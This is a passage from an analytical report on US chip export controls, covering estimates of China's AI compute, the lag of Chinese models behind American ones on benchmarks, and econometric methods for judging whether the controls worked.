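Much of the difference between King's ratio and Rhodium's arises because King compares the chips each side owns, while Rhodium counts all the chips Chinese firms can use, including rented ones. Strict enforcement in Rhodium's scenario means ending remote access and smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licenses. If this doesn't change the American total, a rise in the ratio from 6 to 12 means Chinese firms would lose half their compute. That fits ChinaTalk's figures fairly well, since diverted and rented chips make up 52% of its total, though enforcement can't take back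 chips that are already in China.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute added in a single year can also be far from the ratio of all compute installed. Suppose the United States adds 16 units of compute in one year and 40 the next, while China adds 8 before a new restriction and 2 after it. The American lead in the second year's chips is 20 to 1, but the lead in installed chips is 56 to 10, or less than 6 to 1. If the United States adds 100 units in the third year and China adds 5, the installed lead rises to about 10 to 1. The installed ratio moves toward the yearly ratio, and does so quickly when sales are growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 60% of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the last 12 months.

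IFP's range of 21 to 49 therefore describes new chips and assumes no smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling brought China about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, so the true ratio for new chips without legal exports would have been considerably lower. The two ends of the range depend on whether American companies can make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support and older ones don't. IFP calculated that if companies stayed with 8-bit arithmetic, unlimited H200 sales would have shrunk the American lead in new compute to between 1.3 and 4.0 times, depending mainly on how much China wanted to buy.

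Buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so a performance gap between single chips doesn't translate directly into a gap in total computing power. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that loosening the rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. This changed the price of a given amount of compute, but it didn't make Chinese labs nearly seven times as powerful. IFP estimates that a cluster of H200s could match a cluster of Nvidia's newer B300s for training at about 50% extra cost.

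None of these ratios shows how much computing power one lab can use. If the United States has 60 units of computing power spread evenly over five labs and China has 10, the national lead is 6 to 1. Each American lab has 3 times as much as a Chinese lab that gets 4 of the 10 units, but 12 times as much as one of ten equal Chinese labs. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is about what one American company, xAI, had at the time. The Horinger comparison is closer to the scale of a single training run, but it covers one site running Huawei chips. A lab with Nvidia chips in Malaysia may have access to more computing power than that site provides.

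### What open trade would have supplied

All of these ratios describe current conditions or those that might exist under some future policy. To estimate how much computing power the controls have withheld so far, the analyst still needs the open-trade total, for which there are two kinds of evidence.

One way to estimate the computing power withheld is to look at what Chinese companies have tried to buy. IFP reports that three of them placed orders worth over $16 billion for more than 1.3 million H20s, which is equivalent to about 195,000 H100s. The same money would have bought 640,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the manufacturer's price implied by Epoch AI's list of cases. By this measure, the restriction on better chips denied the three companies about two-thirds of the training compute they were willing to pay for. High gray-market prices are also a sign that the controls are withholding computing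 power, though not that they are deterring AI development. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports racks of B300s selling for $2.8 million, as Nvidia limited how much its cloud partners could rent to Chinese customers.

Orders can overstate or understate demand, however. Companies that expect a ban buy early, so some of the $16 billion may have gone toward stockpiles they wouldn't have needed under open trade. A company that dropped its plans for a frontier model in 2023 placed no orders in 2025, so the figure omits its demand.

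The other kind of evidence is China's share of something related that the United States doesn't restrict, such as data center capacity. According to Everlyn and colleagues, China has about 24 of the world's 111 gigawatts, or 22%. If it had bought the same share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, it would have about 4.3 million. It has about 2.8 million by ChinaTalk's count, so by this estimate the controls withheld 34% of the computing power China would otherwise have.

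This estimate is crude. The controls may have discouraged Chinese companies from building data centers, which would make 22% too low, and published figures for China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. The world total is also uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated one version of it by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is 5% of the world's compute but more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. Our estimate can still show which assumptions matter, so the table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

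| Assumption | Range tried | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 to 570,000 | 35% to 31% |
| Domestic chips | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 42% to 29% |
| Diverted chips | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 40% to 13% |
| Rented capacity | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 44% to 16% |
| China's share of world compute under open trade | 15% to 40% | 5% to 64% |

Varying the last row changes the result about twice as much as varying any other. At the upper end of its range, China would have had nearly as much computing power as the United States, as in IFP's scenario with the highest Chinese demand. The lower end is close to the break-even point of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If open trade would have given China no more than that, the controls withheld no computing power overall, because smuggling, renting and domestic production made up for all the chips they blocked.

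The most important assumption in a forecast depends on the year being forecast. In Rhodium's scenarios, the main variable in 2027 is enforcement, which doubles the gap. By 2030, under strict enforcement, it is Chinese chip production, which determines whether the gap is 17-fold or fivefold. An analyst judging whether the November 2026 rule is working should therefore look first at rented capacity. SMIC's factories and Huawei's memory supply matter more for judging whether the controls will have been worthwhile by 2030.

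A cap on imports by Beijing is the main thing that could lower China's open-trade share to 15% for the years up to 2025, but there is little evidence that Beijing would have imposed one. Chinese companies bought A100s, A800s, H800s and then about 1.5 million H20s for as long as Washington allowed it, and Chinese regulators moved against the H20 only after the United States had restricted it and then relented. If Beijing acted because the controls had made it wary of relying on American chips, the cap is an effect of the controls, and an estimate of a world without controls should leave it out. In that case, the 69% in the invented example is a better guide than the 29%, and some of the compute that China refused in 2026 should count as withheld by the controls.

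## Judging whether less computing power slowed the models

Chinese models trail American ones by less than one would expect from the shortage of chips. Computing power may matter less than supporters of the controls think, or Chinese labs may have found substitutes for it. Comparing only each country's best model may also miss much of the damage from the controls. To choose between these explanations, an analyst first has to estimate how long a lag the shortage should cause.

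### Converting a compute gap into months

A lab with 1/k of the leaders' computing power trails them by T = ln k / ln g years if both grow their computing power g-fold a year, according to the formula given earlier for a growing requirement. At fourfold annual growth, computing power increases 4 times in one year and 16 times in two, so a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power is about 1.7 years behind.

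| Compute gap | Lag if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Lag if it grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| 5-fold | 21 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 30 months | 20 months |
| 20-fold | 39 months | 26 months |

The first growth rate is roughly that of AI chip sales. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, and chips have also come to provide more computing power per dollar, so fourfold a year is a reasonable round figure for growth in the computing power used in those runs. If the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, as Parrack estimated, Chinese models should be 19 to 29 months behind at these growth rates.

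### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 through 2025, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and was never shorter than four months.

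The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5, released by OpenAI eight months earlier. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, would have had about a 93% chance.

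On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some private ones, which are harder for a developer to train for. A test that nearly every model passes can't measure the gap between them. V4 scored 97% on one set of math problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

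CAISI belongs to a government that wants its controls to succeed, but others have found lags of similar length. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put one of those two models six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking.

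Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so comparing open and closed models is a fair substitute for comparing the two countries. Epoch AI (2026) compared them on its main index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time.

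| Measure | Models compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Same index, since January 2026 | Best open and best closed | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Tests in five fields, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | 8 months | CAISI |
| Overall ability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
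| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and best closed | 4 months | UK AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and best closed | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 and best closed | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | Best open and best closed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Progress Index, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and best closed | 93 days | Raschka |

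All of these lags are far shorter than 19 months, but none is exact. The 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is counted to December 3. It falls to 64 days if counted to November 4, when Moonshot released the weights, and to 52 if counted to October 23, when Moonshot announced the model. A lag is always shortest when measured on release day, because it grows by a day every day until the next release. All the figures also leave out models that American labs have built but not released.

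The size of a lag can also look different in points than in months. The four-month average lag since January 2026 corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take seven months. The frontier may have risen faster in 2026, or in big jumps. The day after an American release leaps ahead, this kind of method counts a Chinese model that had been level as one day behind, however many points it trails by. A percentage is even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart, but we can't convert that to months without knowing how fast the scores were rising.

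Trends also depend on the choice of benchmark. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's headline Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around December 3. Dborin didn't believe it, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. That skepticism was justified. Although *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the headline index, by December 4 it trailed the top closed models there by 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

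### Why the lag is shorter than the chip gap suggests

The simple conversion assumes that models improve only because labs use more computing power. They also improve because labs find ways to get more from each chip, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows a-fold a year and new methods reach the trailing lab d years late, the expected lag becomes

T = (ln k + d ln a) / (ln g + ln a).

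The table applies this to a tenfold gap in national computing power. Each row adds one assumption to those above it. The numbers in the row for efficiency growth and in every row below it are invented.

| Assumption | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold a year and methods never improve | 20 months |
| Methods improve threefold a year on both sides | 11 months |
| New methods reach Chinese labs six months late | 14 months |
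| The gap between the leading labs is only fourfold | 9 months |
| Chinese labs get twice as much from each chip | 6 months |

Shared methods shorten the lag because a lab short of chips still benefits from everyone's discoveries, many of which are public. For example, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, mention vLLM, free software that Chinese labs can download to serve two to four times as many requests with the same chips.

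The fourth row applies if China concentrates its chips in fewer labs than the United States does. Concentration helps China's best model but leaves fewer chips for everyone else, including companies that might otherwise have started a frontier program.

The last row could come from better engineering or from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's owner has already run the experiments that made those answers good. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs achieve with domestic chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. They put distillation in the second group, along with smuggled chips and espionage, and single it out because they think it matters a lot and is relatively easy to restrict.

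Distillation would also help explain why the lag has been fairly steady. A lab that learns from American models improves whenever they do, but has trouble passing them. It may also end up with the same weaknesses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible, because safeguards on the public versions of American models leave few examples of such work to learn from, but it hasn't been proven.

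The six-month estimate is within the range of measured lags, but that doesn't confirm the assumptions behind it. The expected lag would also be six months if the leading American labs had ten times the computing power of the leading Chinese labs and distillation made each Chinese chip five times as useful. To tell which assumptions are right, an analyst would need to know how many chips each lab has and how much the Chinese labs train on American models' answers.

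### What DeepSeek's models show

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. Raschka estimates that R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it was released. Critics of the controls took the two models as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters reply that DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia made for China. Jin and colleagues confirm that these chips complied with the export rules at the time Nvidia made them.

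DeepSeek showed that the H800's slower links were not much of an obstacle, so the October 2022 rule failed in that respect. But chips last for years, so a model DeepSeek trained on H800s in 2024 can't show whether the tighter rule of November 2023 worked.

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Even the lowest estimates of China's supply would cover many runs of that size, so export controls were unlikely to prevent one and could only make much larger runs harder. But a company that wanted to rent a cluster like V3's today would come under the November 2026 rule, because the cluster's processing performance would be nearly three times the threshold.

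DeepSeek V4 Pro is a better case for judging the later rules, because DeepSeek developed it after they had been in force for some time. Its lag on CAISI's tests was eight months, about twice R1's 130 days. The two figures come from different tests, so the longer lag may not mean that the rules had begun to slow DeepSeek. On the public tests that DeepSeek chose, V4's lag would be shorter than R1's.

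### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient

Some critics argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese labs to become more efficient. If these gains required a chip shortage, labs with plenty of chips should not have made similar gains.

Developers with unrestricted access to chips also made efficiency gains, many of them before DeepSeek released V3. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, before V3's release. One of the main ways V3 saves computing power is by dividing the model into many "experts" and using only a few of them for each piece of text. Google researchers had applied this idea to language models in 2017, five years before the controls, and Meta used it in Llama 4.

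The data behind Epoch AI's index allow a more direct comparison. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
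| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |

Export rules did not limit OpenAI's supply of chips, yet gpt-oss-120b matched R1 with only about 20% more computing power. But it came out almost seven months later, so OpenAI could have learned from DeepSeek's published methods. Grok 3 is better evidence for the critics' view. xAI used nearly 90 times as much computing power as DeepSeek for about the same score, as we might expect of a lab that found chips easier to get than engineers' time. The compute figures for Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are less certain than those for R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but no plausible error would explain a 90-fold difference.

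Running costs also suggest that both sides had similar efficiency by 2026. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of about the same ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Scarcity probably influenced what Chinese researchers worked on. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted toward compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little computing power. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese projects based on language models also gained more "forks" (copies that other programmers make to work on) than American projects did, but only about one extra per project every seven weeks. This evidence shows an association, some of which could be due to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The clearest example of a gain due to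 the controls may be the software DeepSeek wrote to keep V3's chips calculating while they exchanged data, which was especially valuable on the H800 because of its slow links.

But an efficiency gain helps a lab catch up only until its competitors use it too. If a Chinese lab discovers how to get twice as much from each chip and publishes the method, an American lab with ten times as many chips can also double its output and keep its tenfold lead. The controls could therefore have made Chinese labs more inventive without helping them catch up.

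### Fewer experiments, fewer users and less reliable models

A lab with less computing power can protect its main model by cutting back on everything else. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 10 to train its main model, while a Chinese lab has 20 and uses 8. The American lab has five times as much computing power in total, but uses only 1.25 times as much to train its main model. It has 90 units left for experiments and for answering users, which is 7.5 times the Chinese lab's 12.

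A lab that runs fewer experiments tests fewer ideas, but this may not harm its models until a year or two later. The lab can also delay the harm by using other labs' results. How far its models lag today is therefore a poor measure of how much a shortage of experiments will eventually matter.

The popularity of Chinese models doesn't show that their developers have enough chips to serve users either. Anyone can run an open-weight model, including American companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. When an American company runs a Chinese model, the model spreads without using scarce Chinese chips, but its developer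 may earn nothing. Better measures of the shortage would be how many requests Chinese labs serve on their own chips, and how often they limit customers' use or make them wait.

Cloutier and colleagues also argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set can't track the gap over several years. They say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming that Anthropic built its business on. The claim about R1 is probably too strong, since Jin and colleagues found that developers in both countries adopted DeepSeek's models quickly. Still, two models with similar test scores can differ greatly in how much work customers trust them to do.

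Reliability is part of that difference. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Recording only whether a model ever succeeded would make all three look equal. At these rates, Kimi K3 would need about ten attempts per success and the closed models fewer than two. Less reliable models therefore use more computing power for the same result, which is a particular problem for a country short of it.

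### What a steady lag can and cannot prove

Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would have been under open trade. Epoch AI's index data start in January 2023, three months after the first broad controls, so they can't be used to compare the gap before and after the controls began.

A steady seven-month lag could mean that the controls did nothing and Chinese labs would have been seven months behind anyway. It could also mean that the labs would have caught up if they had had more chips, or that they would have fallen further behind without distillation. The lag does contradict the stronger claims that Chinese labs have drawn level with the American frontier on the broader measures, or that the controls have kept them years behind it.

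Labs that can buy chips freely give a rough idea of what might have happened without the controls. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to chips is therefore not enough to keep a lab at the frontier. But most of the strongest American labs keep their models closed, so this compares a lab outside America's top tier with China's best. A Chinese lab with unlimited chips might have done much better than Amazon.

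An analyst can at least set limits on how much of the lag the controls caused. CAISI estimates V4's lag at eight months. If Chinese labs would not have overtaken American ones under open trade, and the controls didn't help them, the controls caused between zero and eight months of it.

If its assumptions hold, the formula gives a narrower estimate. With fourfold growth in computing power and threefold growth in efficiency, every doubling of the compute gap adds about 3.3 months to the lag. The previous section's central estimate was that the controls withheld 34% of the computing power China would otherwise have had, which multiplies the gap by about 1.5. If the leading labs lost the same share, the controls added about two months to the lag. The full range of 5% to 64% gives a week to five months. A two-month effect would be hard to detect because the lags differ by more than that from one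 benchmark to another.

If the lag grows in 2027, the chip controls will be only one possible cause. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and cited both the export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training on American models' answers. If both take effect at once, we will not be able to tell from the length of the lag how much each contributed. Evidence from a lab that lost only its chips, or only its access to the answers, would be much more informative.

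## Using changes in the rules as tests

Few labs have lost access to chips without other conditions changing too, but a change in the export rules can come close to creating such a case. When Washington restricts some companies or products but not similar ones, an analyst can compare the two groups before and after the change. Economists call this a natural experiment and have used it to measure how US export controls affected American suppliers and restricted Chinese firms. Those studies did not measure the effect on frontier AI programs.

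### Event studies

An event study looks for a break around a known date. To study share prices, an economist estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then calculates for each day

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b come from an earlier period. Adding up the abnormal returns around an announcement gives investors' estimate of what it cost the company. This works only if investors didn't see the announcement coming and nothing else affected the company in those days.

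*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, used a version of this method on American companies whose Chinese customers had just been added to the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It covered 156 suppliers and 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than the market would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. The shares hardly moved in the ten days before, so the announcements seem to have surprised investors.

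Jin and colleagues used the same approach to track behavior. They counted copies of software projects in the weeks around four American policy dates, using the week before each date as the baseline. But the first two dates, in August and October 2022, were only about eight weeks apart, so a slow response to the first would look like a quick response to the second. They also inferred programmers' region from the time of day, which can't distinguish China from Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan because they share a time zone.

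### Comparing affected and unaffected firms

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group, to remove whatever would have changed anyway:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before).

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which economists call the "parallel trends" assumption. They can check whether the groups moved together before the rule, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

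CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* shows how badly the assumption that affected and unaffected companies would otherwise have followed the same trend can fail. It covers 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries, sorted by whether their managers told investors that the controls had affected them. In the two years after October 2022, research spending rose 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others, compared with the two years before. CSIS rightly doesn't credit the controls with the 41-point difference, because the affected companies sold AI chips and the tools to make them, and demand for AI took off just after the rules came out. When the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, before the boom, research spending rose by about 30% in both groups. The study is decent evidence that the controls did not cripple American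 research, but it can't measure a smaller loss hidden by the boom.

Crosignani and colleagues used a closer comparison, matching each affected supplier with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after. Revenue at the affected suppliers fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, while investment did not fall significantly. These figures may be exaggerated because the main analysis dropped 17 cases in which the customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Including those cases gave similar but less precise results.

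The most useful finding for deterrence is that the affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than they otherwise would have. They also formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. They may have feared prosecution if a customer resold their goods to a listed company, or expected Washington to list more companies soon. Either way, the controls deterred sellers from business that the lists did not forbid.

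The listed Chinese companies replaced many of the suppliers they lost by forming new relationships with Chinese firms, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue also rose at non-American companies that already sold to them. But the number of suppliers doesn't measure the quality of their products, so a supplier of inferior chips still counts as a replacement.

### What happened to restricted Chinese firms

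The best comparison group for Chinese firms comes from an older rule. In 2006 the United States drafted controls on 77 categories of goods with military uses, then removed 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only goods in the removed categories.

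Imports of the controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% overall, so other countries did not make up the difference. Research spending at the affected firms rose by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers filed 361% more patents related to the controlled goods, although the increase was only 0.07 patents per supplier per year. These results are the strongest evidence for the critics' claim that export controls stimulate Chinese innovation.

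A weakness of this study is that officials did not choose the 18 categories at random, but considered each item's military uses, how much of it America exported, and whether other countries sold it. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on their earlier size, growth and research, the increase in patents remained but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The affected firms also sold 3.4% less than the others. It is still unclear whether the patents led to lasting improvements in technology.

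The chip rules don't allow as good a comparison. Nvidia designed many of the chips just below the legal limits to fall there, and Chinese labs buy them instead of the forbidden ones. A rule that restricts one chip therefore changes demand for the chip an analyst would want to compare it with.

Studies of firms on the Entity List have produced conflicting findings on innovation. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, found that innovation suffered. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* both found an increase in research. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied finances instead.

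| Study | Firms | Effect of being on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 182 restricted firms, in a sample of about 28,000 | Fewer and lower-quality patents, with the decline only among firms that had worked with American inventors |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Chinese firms, 2015 to 2022 | No increase in research spending; total assets fell |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.6% the next year |
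| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Publicly traded companies, 2017 to 2022 | More patent applications and research |
| Albertson and colleagues | Public and private firms, 2012 to 2024 | Revenue down 58%, assets 36% and employment 33%; no significant change in solvency |

Some of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue. If a firm's revenue falls by 58% and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity more than doubles even though it does no extra research. Government support matters too, since the study that found a 16.6% rise attributes part of it to Chinese subsidies, which publicly traded companies may find easier to get.

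The 58% fall in revenue is probably not all lost business. Albertson and colleagues could not see whether restricted firms had set up new companies to carry on their work, so some of the revenue may have moved to those companies. The results of Cao and colleagues depend on lost contact with American inventors, which is a different mechanism from a shortage of chips. Consistent with this, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, relative to other fields.

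None of these studies can show whether the chip controls held back frontier AI. Most of their data come from before October 2022, and they measure revenue, suppliers, research budgets and patents. A company can lose half its revenue and still keep its training cluster, or file more patents after giving up on a frontier model. A company that was never on the Entity List but didn't start a frontier program because chips were scarce would count as unaffected.

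### Why synthetic control suits China badly

With only one affected country, an analyst can try to build a comparison from several others. Synthetic control gives each a weight w, chosen so that the weighted mix matches the affected country before the rule. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The effect in a later year is then

China's outcome − (w₁ × country 1's outcome + w₂ × country 2's outcome + …).

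Comparing China with a weighted mix of other countries requires a mix that resembles China, and there isn't one. In an invented example, China has 20 units of computing power, the United States has 60 and no other country has more than 5. Without the United States, no mix can exceed 5. Giving the United States a weight of 27% brings the mix up to about 20, but more than four-fifths of that computing power is then American, so the comparison would mostly track the American AI boom. Using growth rates instead of amounts avoids the difference in size, but makes it no more likely that Japan or France would have grown as China did.

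The controls also affect the comparison countries. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China go to other buyers, and Chinese companies rent capacity in Malaysia that they might have built at home. If the controls reduce China's capacity by 4 units and add 1 to the comparison mix, the estimated loss is 5.

There is also little history to match, because Epoch AI's capability index begins only after the first broad rules. The method could not easily rule out chance either. Analysts usually test a result by treating each comparison country as the target and checking how often the gap is as large as the real target's. With 19 comparison countries, even the best possible result would arise by chance one time in 20.

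The method is more useful for firms, because there are thousands of them. Liu and colleagues combined it with difference-in-differences to check their study of the 2007 rule. The effects on innovation were similar in size, but many were no longer statistically significant, probably because the combined method could use only firms with data for every year.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

Nvidia's chip sales to China twice failed to jump after Washington relaxed its rules, which suggests that American rules were not all that kept the chips out. After Washington reversed its H20 ban in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip, citing security, and Nvidia sold none, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Washington then approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had sold none of those chips by mid-May 2026. Brookings thinks Beijing wanted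 to protect its own chipmakers and expected Washington to change the rules again.

Three weeks after that article appeared, Beijing began to relent. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that this was less than half of what the companies had requested.

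H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in mid-July, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. By August 19, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

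Sales then picked up briefly. On November 17, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, but had stopped shipping them. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company gave no reason for stopping. At the H100's price of about $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, or about 3% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power.

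The number of chips that Chinese companies buy is the smallest of three quantities: what Washington allows, what Beijing allows and what the companies want. In the summer of 2026, Washington's limit may have been as high as a million chips, the companies wanted more than 400,000, and Beijing's limit was under 200,000, up from close to zero before July. An analyst who compared Chinese computing power before and after the American rule changed in January would have found no effect by May, because Beijing was blocking purchases that the companies wanted to make. The analyst might have wrongly concluded that Chinese labs didn't need the chips.

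The large requests also help distinguish deterrence from denial. These companies tried to buy chips as soon as they could, which suggests the earlier controls had denied them chips without reducing their ambitions. The requests are not evidence about companies that had already given up. An analyst could look for those companies among applicants that had no frontier program before the rules changed.

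Beijing's change of mind about American chips is also evidence of a real shortage. It wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, so it had reason to keep American ones out unless they were badly needed. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Beijing signaled in September that it might also allow a different Nvidia chip, as Chinese AI companies struggled to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents. This counts against the view that Chinese companies no longer need American chips, but it doesn't show how much the shortage slowed their model development.

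### How such tests go wrong

Buyers who expect a rule stock up before it takes effect. A company that normally buys 10 units of chips a quarter might learn that a rule will soon limit it to 6. If it buys 18 in the last quarter before the rule, it needs only 2 in the next. Its purchases then fall by 16 units, four times the permanent reduction of 4, but the computing power it uses doesn't fall until the stockpile runs out. Sales data from those two quarters would therefore overstate the rule's effect, while data on models trained before the stockpile runs out would show no effect.

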